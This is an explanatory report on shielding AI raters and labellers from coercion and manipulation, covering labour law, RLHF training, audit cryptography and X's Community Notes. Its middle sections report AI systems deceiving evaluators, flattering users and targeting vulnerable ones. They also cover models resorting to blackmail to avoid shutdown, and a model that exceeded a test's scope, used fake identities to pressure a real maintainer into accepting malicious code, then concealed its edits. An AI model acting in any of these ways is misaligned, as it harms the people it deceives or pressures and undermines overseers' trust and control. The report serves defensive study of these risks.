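The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to what the unions want. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers work done in the EU through digital platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it should apply to many online raters. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. Workers can demand a review of the decision, and they must have a way to contact one another privately. If the facts show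 a platform controls the work, the law presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

Most of the Kenyan workers in these studies do not benefit from that directive. AFP (2025) reported that Kenya has no law on data annotation. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, says no binding global standard covers this work either. It also describes a court challenge by 35 workers to a draft Kenyan business law that they believe would legalise exploitation.

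The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors and the staff of subcontractors as well as employees, and a secrecy agreement cannot cancel its protections. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. But an order to favour a client's model may not break the AI Act or any other law the directive covers, so a rater who reported one might not be protected.

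American protection is narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents at large AI developers. A contractor who compares answers for a vendor would not normally qualify. Federal labour law protects employees who discuss their pay and conditions with one another, but it excludes independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the respondents in the American survey.

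### Threats that a secure job does not remove

Security specialists can object that a permanent contract would not stop an armed group from threatening a moderator whose home address it knows, or help a rater whom a persuasive model has misled. Longer time limits would let raters check answers they find suspicious, but a rater who suspects nothing has no reason to use the extra time.

The unions' best argument that job security helps against an armed group is that secure workers are more likely to report a threat, although the moderators in Nairobi reported theirs without secure jobs. No study has measured how much job security increases reporting. If better protection raised each rater's chance of reporting from 5% to 20%, the chance that 39 threatened raters all kept quiet would fall from about 1 in 7 to about 1 in 6,000. The benefit would be much smaller for a single expert, whose chance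 of keeping quiet would fall only from 95% to 80%.

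## Can defences work when the pressure comes from the AI being rated?

A misleading answer may cause even a well-paid rater with a secure job to record a false label. An AI system can put pressure on raters in two ways. In learned manipulation, training favours whatever sways raters, even if nobody intended it and the model has no plan to influence anyone. In deliberate pressure, a model threatens, deceives or recruits particular people as a step towards some goal. Most defences assume a coercer who has to find a victim, make a demand and check the result, but learned manipulation requires none of these steps.

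### How training rewards influence that nobody intended

Learned manipulation starts with chance differences between a model's answers to the same prompt, some of which are more flattering or confident than others. If raters prefer those answers, training makes them more common, and the reward model cannot distinguish a preference for flattery from a preference for accuracy.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this process could produce models that mislead people. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct, without telling them which came from before training and which from after. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten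 minutes for each program.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people approve their work more often. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs, and by 6.0 and 9.4 points in two versions of the story task. In one of those versions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators usually ran.

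Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the study's code. It cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions, and the reward model didn't receive the stories at all. The model could therefore raise its score only by sounding convincing. When they repaired one version of the story task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

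The evaluators in the original study did have the stories, so their mistakes are still good evidence that a model trained to sound convincing can mislead people who have little time to check. The study is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Micah Carroll, helped lead the other main study from 2024.

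In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, who asked for emotional support, political opinions, travel bookings or advice on risky choices. The booking tool always failed, but the users could not see this. The chatbot learned to tell them that it had made the booking, because admitting the error earned bad ratings.

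Williams and colleagues' most worrying result came from emotional support conversations in which only 2% of users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An audit of 100 random conversations would include about two with such users on average, and would miss them entirely 13% of the time. The users were simulated, so the study shows that a chatbot can learn to target a vulnerable minority, but not how large that minority is among real people.

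### From user ratings to a withdrawn update

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

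OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that its changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The company also concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but ordinary users rated it well in trials and the company went ahead. Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy. A few careful testers had noticed something that far more users had missed or enjoyed, so collecting more user ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

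Flattery appeals to raters directly, but Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that training can also strengthen a bias that raters do not like. They built a model whose better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI", while its answers without the word were poor. The experiment then went through the usual stages:

1. **Labels.** GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each prompt. In 41% of cases the best answer contained the word and the worst did not, and the reverse happened in only 0.1%. A survey of people gave similar figures of 36% and 1.3%.
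2. **Reward model.** Hahm and colleagues then tested pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they contained the word. The reward model preferred the version with it 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 had preferred the version without it 79% of the time.
3. **Training.** The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to almost 100%.

The raters had judged quality honestly, but the reward model learned to favour the word as well. Hahm and colleagues got similar results with more harmful biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and self-preservation by the model. In these tests they selected the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers instead of retraining the model. They planted every bias deliberately, and whether ordinary training creates such links between quality and bias is unknown. But someone with access to a model's earlier training could plant one without threatening or bribing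 any raters.

Developers would have trouble detecting these habits afterwards. Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting deliberately planted flaws, but it did no better than chance on their models. Hahm and colleagues' own detector had a false positive rate of 56%.

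### Models that threaten or deceive particular people

The best-known evidence of deliberate pressure comes from simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

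The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't predict how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. In a variant that asked the model to consider whether it was being tested, Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

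In July 2026, a model put pressure on a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

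Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but it also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

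In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the attack in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer therefore cannot rely on a model's own answer about whether it would put pressure on raters.

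Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning and warn that it could mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent.

In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0–1% for newer Claude models. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the researchers were testing whether they would behave as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the lower rate came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's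 rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Neither the blackmail tests nor the AISI incident involved raters. But the maintainer's job resembled an expert reviewer's, since one person's approval decided whether the code went in. A model would also need a reason to influence its rating and a way to reach the rater. A rater who compares two short answers in a closed interface gives the model little opportunity, but one who supervises an agent with email and internet access is more exposed.

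### What the five approaches can still do

Preventing raters from proving how they labelled doesn't stop a model from learning to manipulate them. A human coercer needs proof of how a rater labelled, but RLHF adjusts the model to what raters preferred, so no developer can hide the overall result from the training process and still use it. A decoy account would not help either, because a deceived rater would enter the same false label in both accounts.

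Hiding raters' identities is more useful. Mythos 5 could research the maintainers because they worked in public under known account names. A model that cannot find out who is rating it cannot threaten that person by name or search their private emails for secrets. Anonymity also limits learned manipulation. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so training can only favour tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot's users are easier to target because they reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

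A duress signal can be simpler when the threat comes from an AI. If the model sees only the text of the conversation, the rater can press a "report" button instead of entering a second password. If the model can read the company's email or the rater's screen, the report has to go through a channel the model cannot access. If the model persuades raters instead of threatening them, they won't report it because they don't know that anything is wrong. Persuasion also doesn't produce the conflicting labels needed to count cases of coercion.

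Developers should be careful about using such reports in training. If every reported threat lowered the model's score, training might teach the model to stop making threats, or to apply pressure in ways raters did not report. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, which also let it avoid admitting the error. It would be safer to send reports to investigators and keep some of them out of training, to test whether the model had really changed.

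Insider-threat measures work best against deliberate pressure, provided the company treats the AI as an insider too. A model under test should have no access to rater lists, staff email or any website it does not need. After the July incident, AISI decided to restrict internet access in its cybersecurity tests and monitor them live. Its security team had noticed the attack only because of unusual network traffic. Identity checks on reviewers become more valuable, since fake accounts could otherwise supply the second approval that a two-person rule requires. None of these controls would stop a misleading answer, which reaches the rater through the approved channel.

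Adding raters can make learned manipulation worse. The table applies Wen and colleagues' figures for one version of the story task to panels that decide by majority. It assumes that each evaluator decides independently and is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

| Wrong answers accepted by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 41% | 65% |
| A majority of three | 37% | 72% |
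| A majority of eleven | 27% | 85% |

A larger panel makes fewer mistakes when most evaluators reject a wrong answer, as they do before training. After training, most accept it, so a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong. Random assignment and weighting by reliability don't solve this, because the evaluators who agree with the misled majority would look the most reliable.

Larger panels help when only a few people are susceptible. If 2% of raters would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, a random panel of three has about a 0.1% chance of including two or more of them. Before training on conversations that users liked, a developer could therefore have such panels review them. This would have caught the crudest advice in Williams and colleagues' simulation. It might not catch milder harmful advice, since their emotional support chatbot still became harmful when it was trained only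 on borderline conversations that an AI judge had passed.

Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem in Wen and colleagues' study. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct judgment in the story task and $1.50 for each wrong one, and many still accepted false answers. Independence helps somewhat, because an adviser who isn't afraid of losing the contract can more easily tell a developer that a popular model seems "off", but the developer must still be willing to listen.

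### Changing what raters see and when they judge

Since the five approaches mostly protect raters from people, developers also need measures that act on the text itself. The simplest is to have raters judge finished answers to prompts that other people wrote, instead of talking freely with the model. The model would then learn nothing about the individual rater and could not adapt to their replies. Raters in an early Anthropic project did talk with the model, and Williams and colleagues think this kind of set-up exposes raters to the same targeting that users face.

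The drawback is that some faults appear only in long conversations. A developer could have one group of people talk to the model and a second group, unknown to the model, rate the transcripts. The raters could still believe a false claim in the text, but the model would have tailored any flattery to someone else. No published test appears to have measured how much this separation helps.

Developers could also have a separate program reword both answers in the same plain style before anyone rates them. This would remove flattery and threats and make differences in tone or apparent confidence affect ratings less, but it would leave false claims in place. The program could also introduce errors, and raters could no longer judge style, which developers often want to improve.

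Hahm and colleagues found evidence that hiding a word from raters may not stop it from becoming more common. Suppose the program removed the word "AI" from every answer, and the better answer had originally contained it. Raters would still choose that answer, and if the developer attached their choice to the original text, the reward model would learn to favour the word. The developer would have to train the reward model on the reworded text, and even this might not be enough. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models that gave higher scores to answers without the word when quality was similar. Selecting the highest-scoring answers still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better.

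Breaking the link between the bias and quality did prevent the bias from growing. When Hahm and colleagues built a model whose answers were about equally good with and without the word, selecting the best answers did not make the word more common. A developer could therefore rewrite good answers to remove a suspected bias and add them to the comparisons, but would first have to know what to look for. More general remedies were disappointing. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the share of biased answers to 59% and 67%, but the trained model's answers also improved much less.

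Raters could also wait to judge an answer until its results are known. A user who reaches the airport without a ticket is unlikely to praise the chatbot that claimed to have booked one. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a faster version in which evaluators saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback. Models trained this way on shopping, restaurant and course recommendations served users' goals better than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

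The delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users who followed bad advice enjoyed themselves at first and then rated the chatbot more highly. A rating the next day could have rewarded that advice even more than an immediate one. Many answers also have no clear outcome, or one that depends on many other things. Waiting therefore works better for bookings, purchases and computer programs than for political questions or advice about a marriage.

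Developers can find faults in a program before it is used. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full set for each problem contained about 34. Showing raters the results of other people's tests would make it much harder to pass off a faulty program as correct. The developer should keep some tests out of training so that the model cannot learn to pass only the tests that affect its score.

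### Replacing human raters with AI models

An AI rater has no family to threaten, no rent to pay and no home address in a vendor's files. A developer can also rerun it on the same comparison to see whether its answer changes. Replacing human raters with AI would therefore remove most of the threats and bribes that outsiders use against raters, but it would make the people who choose the AI rater and write its instructions more attractive targets.

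The text that AI raters judge can sway them. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 favoured the biased answers about as strongly as people did. The AI judge in Williams and colleagues' study detected open encouragement of harm fairly well, but was much worse at detecting when a chatbot steered users away from a booking. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models can get AI overseers to approve things they would otherwise reject.

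Copies of one model are also likely to share its weaknesses, so a hundred copies may provide little more independent evidence than one. Human raters differ in what they know and what flatters them. An AI rater from the same developer as the model it judges might also share that model's blind spots.

A panel of people and AI raters could reduce the risk if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI rater each accept 40% of misleading wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve an answer lets through only 16%. If they accept the same wrong answers, the figure stays at 40%. A developer could measure the overlap by giving both raters answers that experts had already checked without a time limit, including some from a model trained to mislead. Where the person and the AI rater disagreed, an expert could examine the answer before anyone used the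 label.

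## Can labels be kept secret and still be audited?

Whether people judge alone or alongside AI raters, a developer needs to know which labels came from the same person in order to find careless raters or remove forced labels. But a coercer who sees that record can use it to check whether the person obeyed.

### How quality control creates receipts

Gold questions put raters at risk only if their scores are shown. If a coercer orders a rater to label at random and the rater's dashboard then shows nine out of ten gold questions right, the coercer can be fairly sure that the rater disobeyed.

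Agreement scores can reveal a single label. Suppose a rater has agreed with the majority on 80 of 99 comparisons, a score of 80.8%. After one more label, the score rises to 81% if the rater sided with the majority and falls to 80% if not. A coercer who knows which answer most people preferred can work out the rater's choice from the change. A page listing the rater's past tasks and answers would show the choice directly.

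Managers usually see more of the rating data than raters do. For example, if a vendor's dashboard shows how often each rater preferred the client's model, a manager who wants that model to win can see who is not cooperating.

Deleting these records would make it harder to identify raters who click at random. If a fifth of raters did so and nobody could identify them, a 70% preference for answer A among the rest would appear as 66%.

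### Records that reveal less

Quality-control staff can work with rater numbers instead of names. If the vendor used a public formula to produce the numbers, anyone could run the formula on every name in the workforce and look for a match. The conversion therefore needs a secret key, and dividing the key between two custodians prevents either from identifying a rater alone:

1. The vendor's payroll office uses its key to turn each rater's name into a code, which it gives to the rater.
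2. The rater takes the code to an outside custodian, such as an auditing firm. The custodian uses a second key to turn it into a rater number and issues a login under that number.
3. Quality-control staff see the rater numbers and labels. The custodian tells payroll how many hours each code worked.

If a rater reports a threat, payroll uses its key to recompute the rater's code. The custodian then uses the second key to turn that code into the rater number and find the affected labels.

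Replacing raters' names with numbers protects them less than it seems to. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew only a little about a Netflix subscriber could easily find that person's record among the anonymous film ratings of 500,000 subscribers. A rater who keeps one number for years has the same problem, since one recognised label exposes all the others. Changing the number with each project limits the damage, but doing several tasks in one sitting can reveal that two pseudonyms belong to the same person (*Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums*, 2022). The custodian should therefore round the hours it reports and remove exact times from the labels.

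A tamper-evident log protects against a different danger, which is that someone changes labels after raters have recorded them. The log accepts new entries but no edits. For each entry, a computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry, and combines it with the earlier fingerprints. If an outsider keeps a copy of each day's final fingerprint, nobody can rewrite an old label without creating a mismatch with that copy. If the fingerprints are arranged in a tree, about 20 of them are enough to prove that a label is in a log of a million.

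The log itself could become a receipt. Because a label may have only two possible values, anyone could calculate the fingerprint for each and see which one is in the log. Adding a secret random number to every entry prevents this. But if raters receive their random numbers to check their own labels, a coercer can demand those numbers.

Josh Benaloh, who helped introduce receipt-freeness, devised a way around this for elections that could be adapted to labels. The software encrypts a label and commits to the result. The rater can then either submit it or have the software reveal what it encrypted. A revealed label doesn't count, so it can't show a coercer what the rater submitted, and the rater enters the label again. Software that changes labels cannot predict which ones raters will test. If raters test one label in 20, they have a 95% chance of catching the software by the time it has changed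 59 labels. The rater's device must not keep the random numbers used to encrypt submitted labels, because a coercer could use them to decrypt those labels.

Encryption also allows a proof that every valid label counted. Some methods let several authorities add up encrypted labels without decrypting them individually. The authorities then jointly decrypt the total for each comparison and publish a proof that it is correct. This is enough to fit an ordinary reward model. With a labels for A, b labels for B and a difference Δ between the two scores, a comparison contributes the following to the quantity that training maximises:

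a × ln σ(Δ) + b × ln σ(−Δ)

Nothing in it depends on who gave which label. But the authorities should not publish totals from small panels, because those totals can expose individual raters. Giving reliable raters more weight would require more complicated calculations on encrypted data. A correct total doesn't prove that the developer trained on it, so an auditor would have to refit the reward model and compare the results.

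Delaying feedback is much simpler. If a rater's score changes once a week and covers 200 labels, one label moves it by half a percentage point, and a coercer who doesn't know the other labels cannot isolate its effect. But a rater who labels 100 comparisons a day could misapply a rule 500 times before finding out. Practice questions with immediate feedback would reduce this problem without revealing anything about the real labels.

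| Design | Whom raters must trust | Outsiders | Employer or client | AI being rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater numbers with a split key | At least one custodian | Stops them from looking up a rater's labels in one stolen file | Helps if one custodian is independent of both companies | Stops a model from finding raters' names, but not from misleading them |
| Tamper-evident log | An outsider who keeps the fingerprints | Reveals later changes by intruders | Reveals later changes by managers | Reveals later changes by a model with access to the data |
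| Delayed, grouped feedback | Whoever holds the individual labels | Removes an easy receipt | No protection if managers can see the individual labels | No protection |
| Proof of the count | Enough of the authorities to prevent secret decryption | Reveals deleted labels, but not forced ones | Reveals deleted labels, but not forced ones | No protection |

None of these designs stops a coercer who watches the rater's screen. They also cannot show whether a correctly stored label was the rater's own judgment. Checking that requires asking someone to judge the item again.

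### How many labels to check again

A back-check can be cheap if it always exposes an altered label. When a share f of labels is altered, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of labels were altered, checking 300 of them would reveal at least one altered label with 95% probability. The size of the dataset hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

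| Share of labels altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The developer should publish the dataset's fingerprint before anyone draws the sample, so that any later change can be detected. Otherwise, someone who had altered labels could restore the originals wherever auditors planned to look.

These numbers apply when auditors compare stored labels with an untouched copy, because any mismatch then shows tampering or a technical fault. This comparison would miss a forced label, which would be the same in both places. To find one, auditors need a new judgment of the same item, but a different answer would not prove coercion because honest people often disagree.

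At the 63% agreement rate in Anthropic's early project, 300 repeat judgments would produce about 111 honest disagreements. If someone had reversed 1% of the original labels, the expected number would rise by less than one. Auditors would need about 270,000 repeat judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if they knew the normal agreement rate exactly.

Asking the same rater again in private would take fewer checks. If honest raters repeated their own answers 95% of the time, about 4,600 checks would give the same chance of detection. But raters would have to be free of the coercer by then, and those who had been deceived would probably repeat their mistakes.

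### Auditing the result instead of each label

Election officials avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether errors could have changed the winner. The statistician Philip Stark introduced risk-limiting audits for this purpose in 2008. Officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported result, or else count every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of being accepted without a full count.

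In one version, officials start with the number 1. If the reported winner received a share p of the vote, they multiply the number by 2p for each sampled ballot that supports the winner and by 2(1 − p) for each that supports the loser. They stop when the number reaches 20. For a reported share of 60%, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the number has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

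| Reported share for the winner | Average ballots needed if the report is correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 40 |
| 60% | About 150 |
| 52% | About 3,800 |

The audit depends on the paper ballot, which voters can check themselves and faulty software cannot alter afterwards. A labelling project would have to create an equivalent. For example, raters' devices could send a second copy of each label directly to an auditor, without the rater's number. This would expose changes made by the vendor or developer, but the copy would contain forced labels too, just as a paper ballot records a vote that a relative dictated.

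A fresh judgment by a protected rater is a better reference for detecting coercion. Suppose a developer reports that raters preferred its new model to the old one in 60% of comparisons. An auditor could draw comparisons at random, give each to a new rater whom the developer cannot identify, and treat each answer as a ballot. If the report is right, the auditor would need about 150 answers on average to confirm that people prefer the new model. Honest disagreement between raters is not a problem, because the audit measures which model people prefer overall, not which labels are false.

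If the number had not reached 20 by a limit set in advance, the developer could postpone the release. This method suits a decision with a clear outcome but is less useful for training a reward model, because coercion that raised a true preference from 55% to 60% would leave the winner unchanged but still distort the scores. The method also fails if the new raters are as easily misled as the original ones. The auditor would then need experts with enough time to check each answer.

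### Community Notes as a working example

In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes every rating under a pseudonym and still tries to prevent one faction from controlling the outcome. The programme began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was still Twitter. In November 2021, Twitter introduced aliases so that people could take part without showing their usernames (Popular Science's *Twitter’s fledgling misinformation tool is adding aliases* (2021)). Twitter found that most pilot users wanted aliases, and support was strongest among women and Black contributors, according to ETCentric's *Twitter Formalizes Its Birdwatch Program with Aliases, Profiles*.

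Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The central part of the scoring system, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes in detail, then fits this formula to the ratings:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u measures how generous rater u is, and i_n measures how helpful note n is. The last term represents viewpoint. The system infers each rater's viewpoint, f_u, only from past ratings. If a note has a viewpoint of 0.5, the last term raises the predicted rating by 0.3 for a rater at 0.6 and lowers it by 0.3 for a rater at −0.6. Viewpoint can therefore explain most of the support that comes from one side, while support from both sides raises i_n.

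X normally publishes a note when i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several other tests. It recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks. A penalty also pulls each score towards zero, as if about nine extra people had given the note no support. Laprevotte expresses this as:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

In this formula, k is the number of ratings and r is their average after subtracting the other terms. A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. X publishes about 9% of notes.

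X releases the code and data so that anyone can audit the system. One entry on the website Birdwatch Archive shows that a rater identified by a 64-character number marked a note as helpful at 14:38:29 on 17 March 2024.

Raters can prove how they rated a note. According to Princeton University's *Data Collection Details*, users can download a file from X that lists every note they rated, with the verdict and time. The file doesn't contain the public rater number, but *Part II*, the consent form for the same study, says researchers will match participants' information to the public data. A coercer could demand the same file. If the rater changed a verdict in it first, the coercer could look up the note and time in the public data and see the difference. A successful match would also reveal the rater number, and with it the person's other ratings.

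Community Notes is therefore pseudonymous and open to public audit, but it is not receipt-free. Raters must also trust X, which can link accounts to rater numbers. Outsiders can recalculate the scores, but they cannot confirm from the public data that each rater number belongs to a different, independent person.

These weaknesses matter more where critics of the government face arrest. Meta built its own version of Community Notes from X's open-source algorithm and plans to release comparable data. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised the company to leave countries with repressive human rights records out of the first expansion until it could show that contributors' privacy would survive a determined attack. The board also asked for a clear policy on police requests for data. In June, Meta's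 *Community Notes PAO* accepted the board's recommendation only in part. Meta said it would consider the board's criteria but committed to nothing specific on either point.

### How groups can manipulate the ratings

The clearest real case comes from the 2024 British election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. On the posts they targeted, the accounts rated 97% of corrective notes unhelpful. Notes on 84 posts disappeared more often than usual, though some of the group's objections were correct. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and there is no evidence that anyone coerced them.

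Simulations suggest that such groups could do more damage. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. The algorithm has a filter that removes people who often disagree with the final decisions. The filter worked while dishonest raters were rare, but failed once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, because those raters had shifted the consensus used to judge them. Even with only honest raters, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in the large simulations.

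An attacker can also fake agreement between opposing sides. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts that first rated ordinary notes so that they appeared to hold different viewpoints, and could then all support one target note. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold. The analysis covered only the central formula, not X's other defences, and several of the researchers work for X. They say X has since introduced countermeasures.

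The public data lets outsiders look for suspicious voting, but it also lets an attacker estimate every account's viewpoint. Selvam and colleagues found that the 48-hour delay before X releases ratings didn't prevent the attack, because a model could predict a note's viewpoint from its text.

Blocking a note appears easier than promoting one under X's current system. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of target notes, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0%. A coercer who wants to stop a correction may therefore need to threaten only one person. Laprevotte's alternative rule reduced the share that one account could suppress to 5.6%, but raised the share that five could promote to 17.7%.

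X shows notes to users at random, and their ratings are a partial safeguard. Laprevotte used these ratings as an independent check, much like a back-check, and found that about 91% of the "helpful" or "unhelpful" verdicts on X's published notes were "helpful". A labelling vendor can go further by assigning all its tasks at random, which would make it hard for raters to build up a false viewpoint by choosing suitable tasks, or to concentrate on a target.

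Requiring agreement across viewpoints would be most useful for labels on political or moral questions. A coercer would have to control people on both sides, and 20 threatened raters who usually agree with one another might have less effect on a label than a few from opposing groups. But the Oversight Board warns that X's formula assumes people disagree along a single dimension. That may not describe raters who disagree about religion, language and politics at once.

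### When AI writes the notes

X allowed the first AI note writer into Community Notes in September 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that six accounts operated by X itself wrote 55% of the notes rated helpful in September.

Human raters still decide which notes appear, and they seem to like AI-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) published 1,614 notes from their AI writer and compared them with human notes on the same posts. People in the political centre rated the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. Left- and right-leaning raters also preferred them on average, though the advantage shrank towards the extremes. The ratings measure how helpful people found the notes, which may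 differ from how accurate the notes were.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's engineers trained one of their writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful. This creates an incentive for the model to learn manipulation. Another model deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects against an AI that flatters one political side, but not against one whose mistakes convince everybody. In February 2026, X also began letting contributors revise AI drafts through ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). This gives people more influence over the text, but it also gives the AI more information about what they will accept.

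The feedback that X gives AI writers shows how grouping can fail. Successful writers can see running counts of the ratings on their own notes, grouped by verdict and by three broad ranges of viewpoint. X's own software checks the ratings every minute. If someone ordered a rater to act at an agreed time and only one rating arrived in that minute, the change in the counts would reveal the verdict. The risk is narrow because the coercer would need to run a successful AI writer that had written the note. X could reduce it by updating the counts only after several new ratings had arrived.

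### A trial that could settle much of the dispute

No published trial appears to have compared protections by subjecting AI raters to mock bribes or threats. The Boston study of fake voting credentials tested whether people could use them, but nobody tried to coerce the participants. The Gujarat experiment compared ways of paying and checking auditors, not ways of hiding their reports.

A suitable trial could recruit 3,000 raters who agree in advance that someone may try to influence their labels. The organisers would randomly divide them among three designs:

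1. An ordinary dashboard with a task history and an immediate agreement score.
2. Split-key rater numbers with weekly, grouped feedback and no task history.
3. The second design plus a decoy account.

Each design would have five groups of 200 raters. One group would work normally. A second would be offered money to choose a particular answer, and a third would be told they would lose a $20 bonus if they refused. In the fourth group, a coin flip would decide whether each rater obeyed or secretly evaded the coercer, as in Juels and colleagues' definition of coercion resistance. The fifth would judge answers from a model trained to mislead. Other participants would play the coercers and earn money for correctly guessing who had obeyed.

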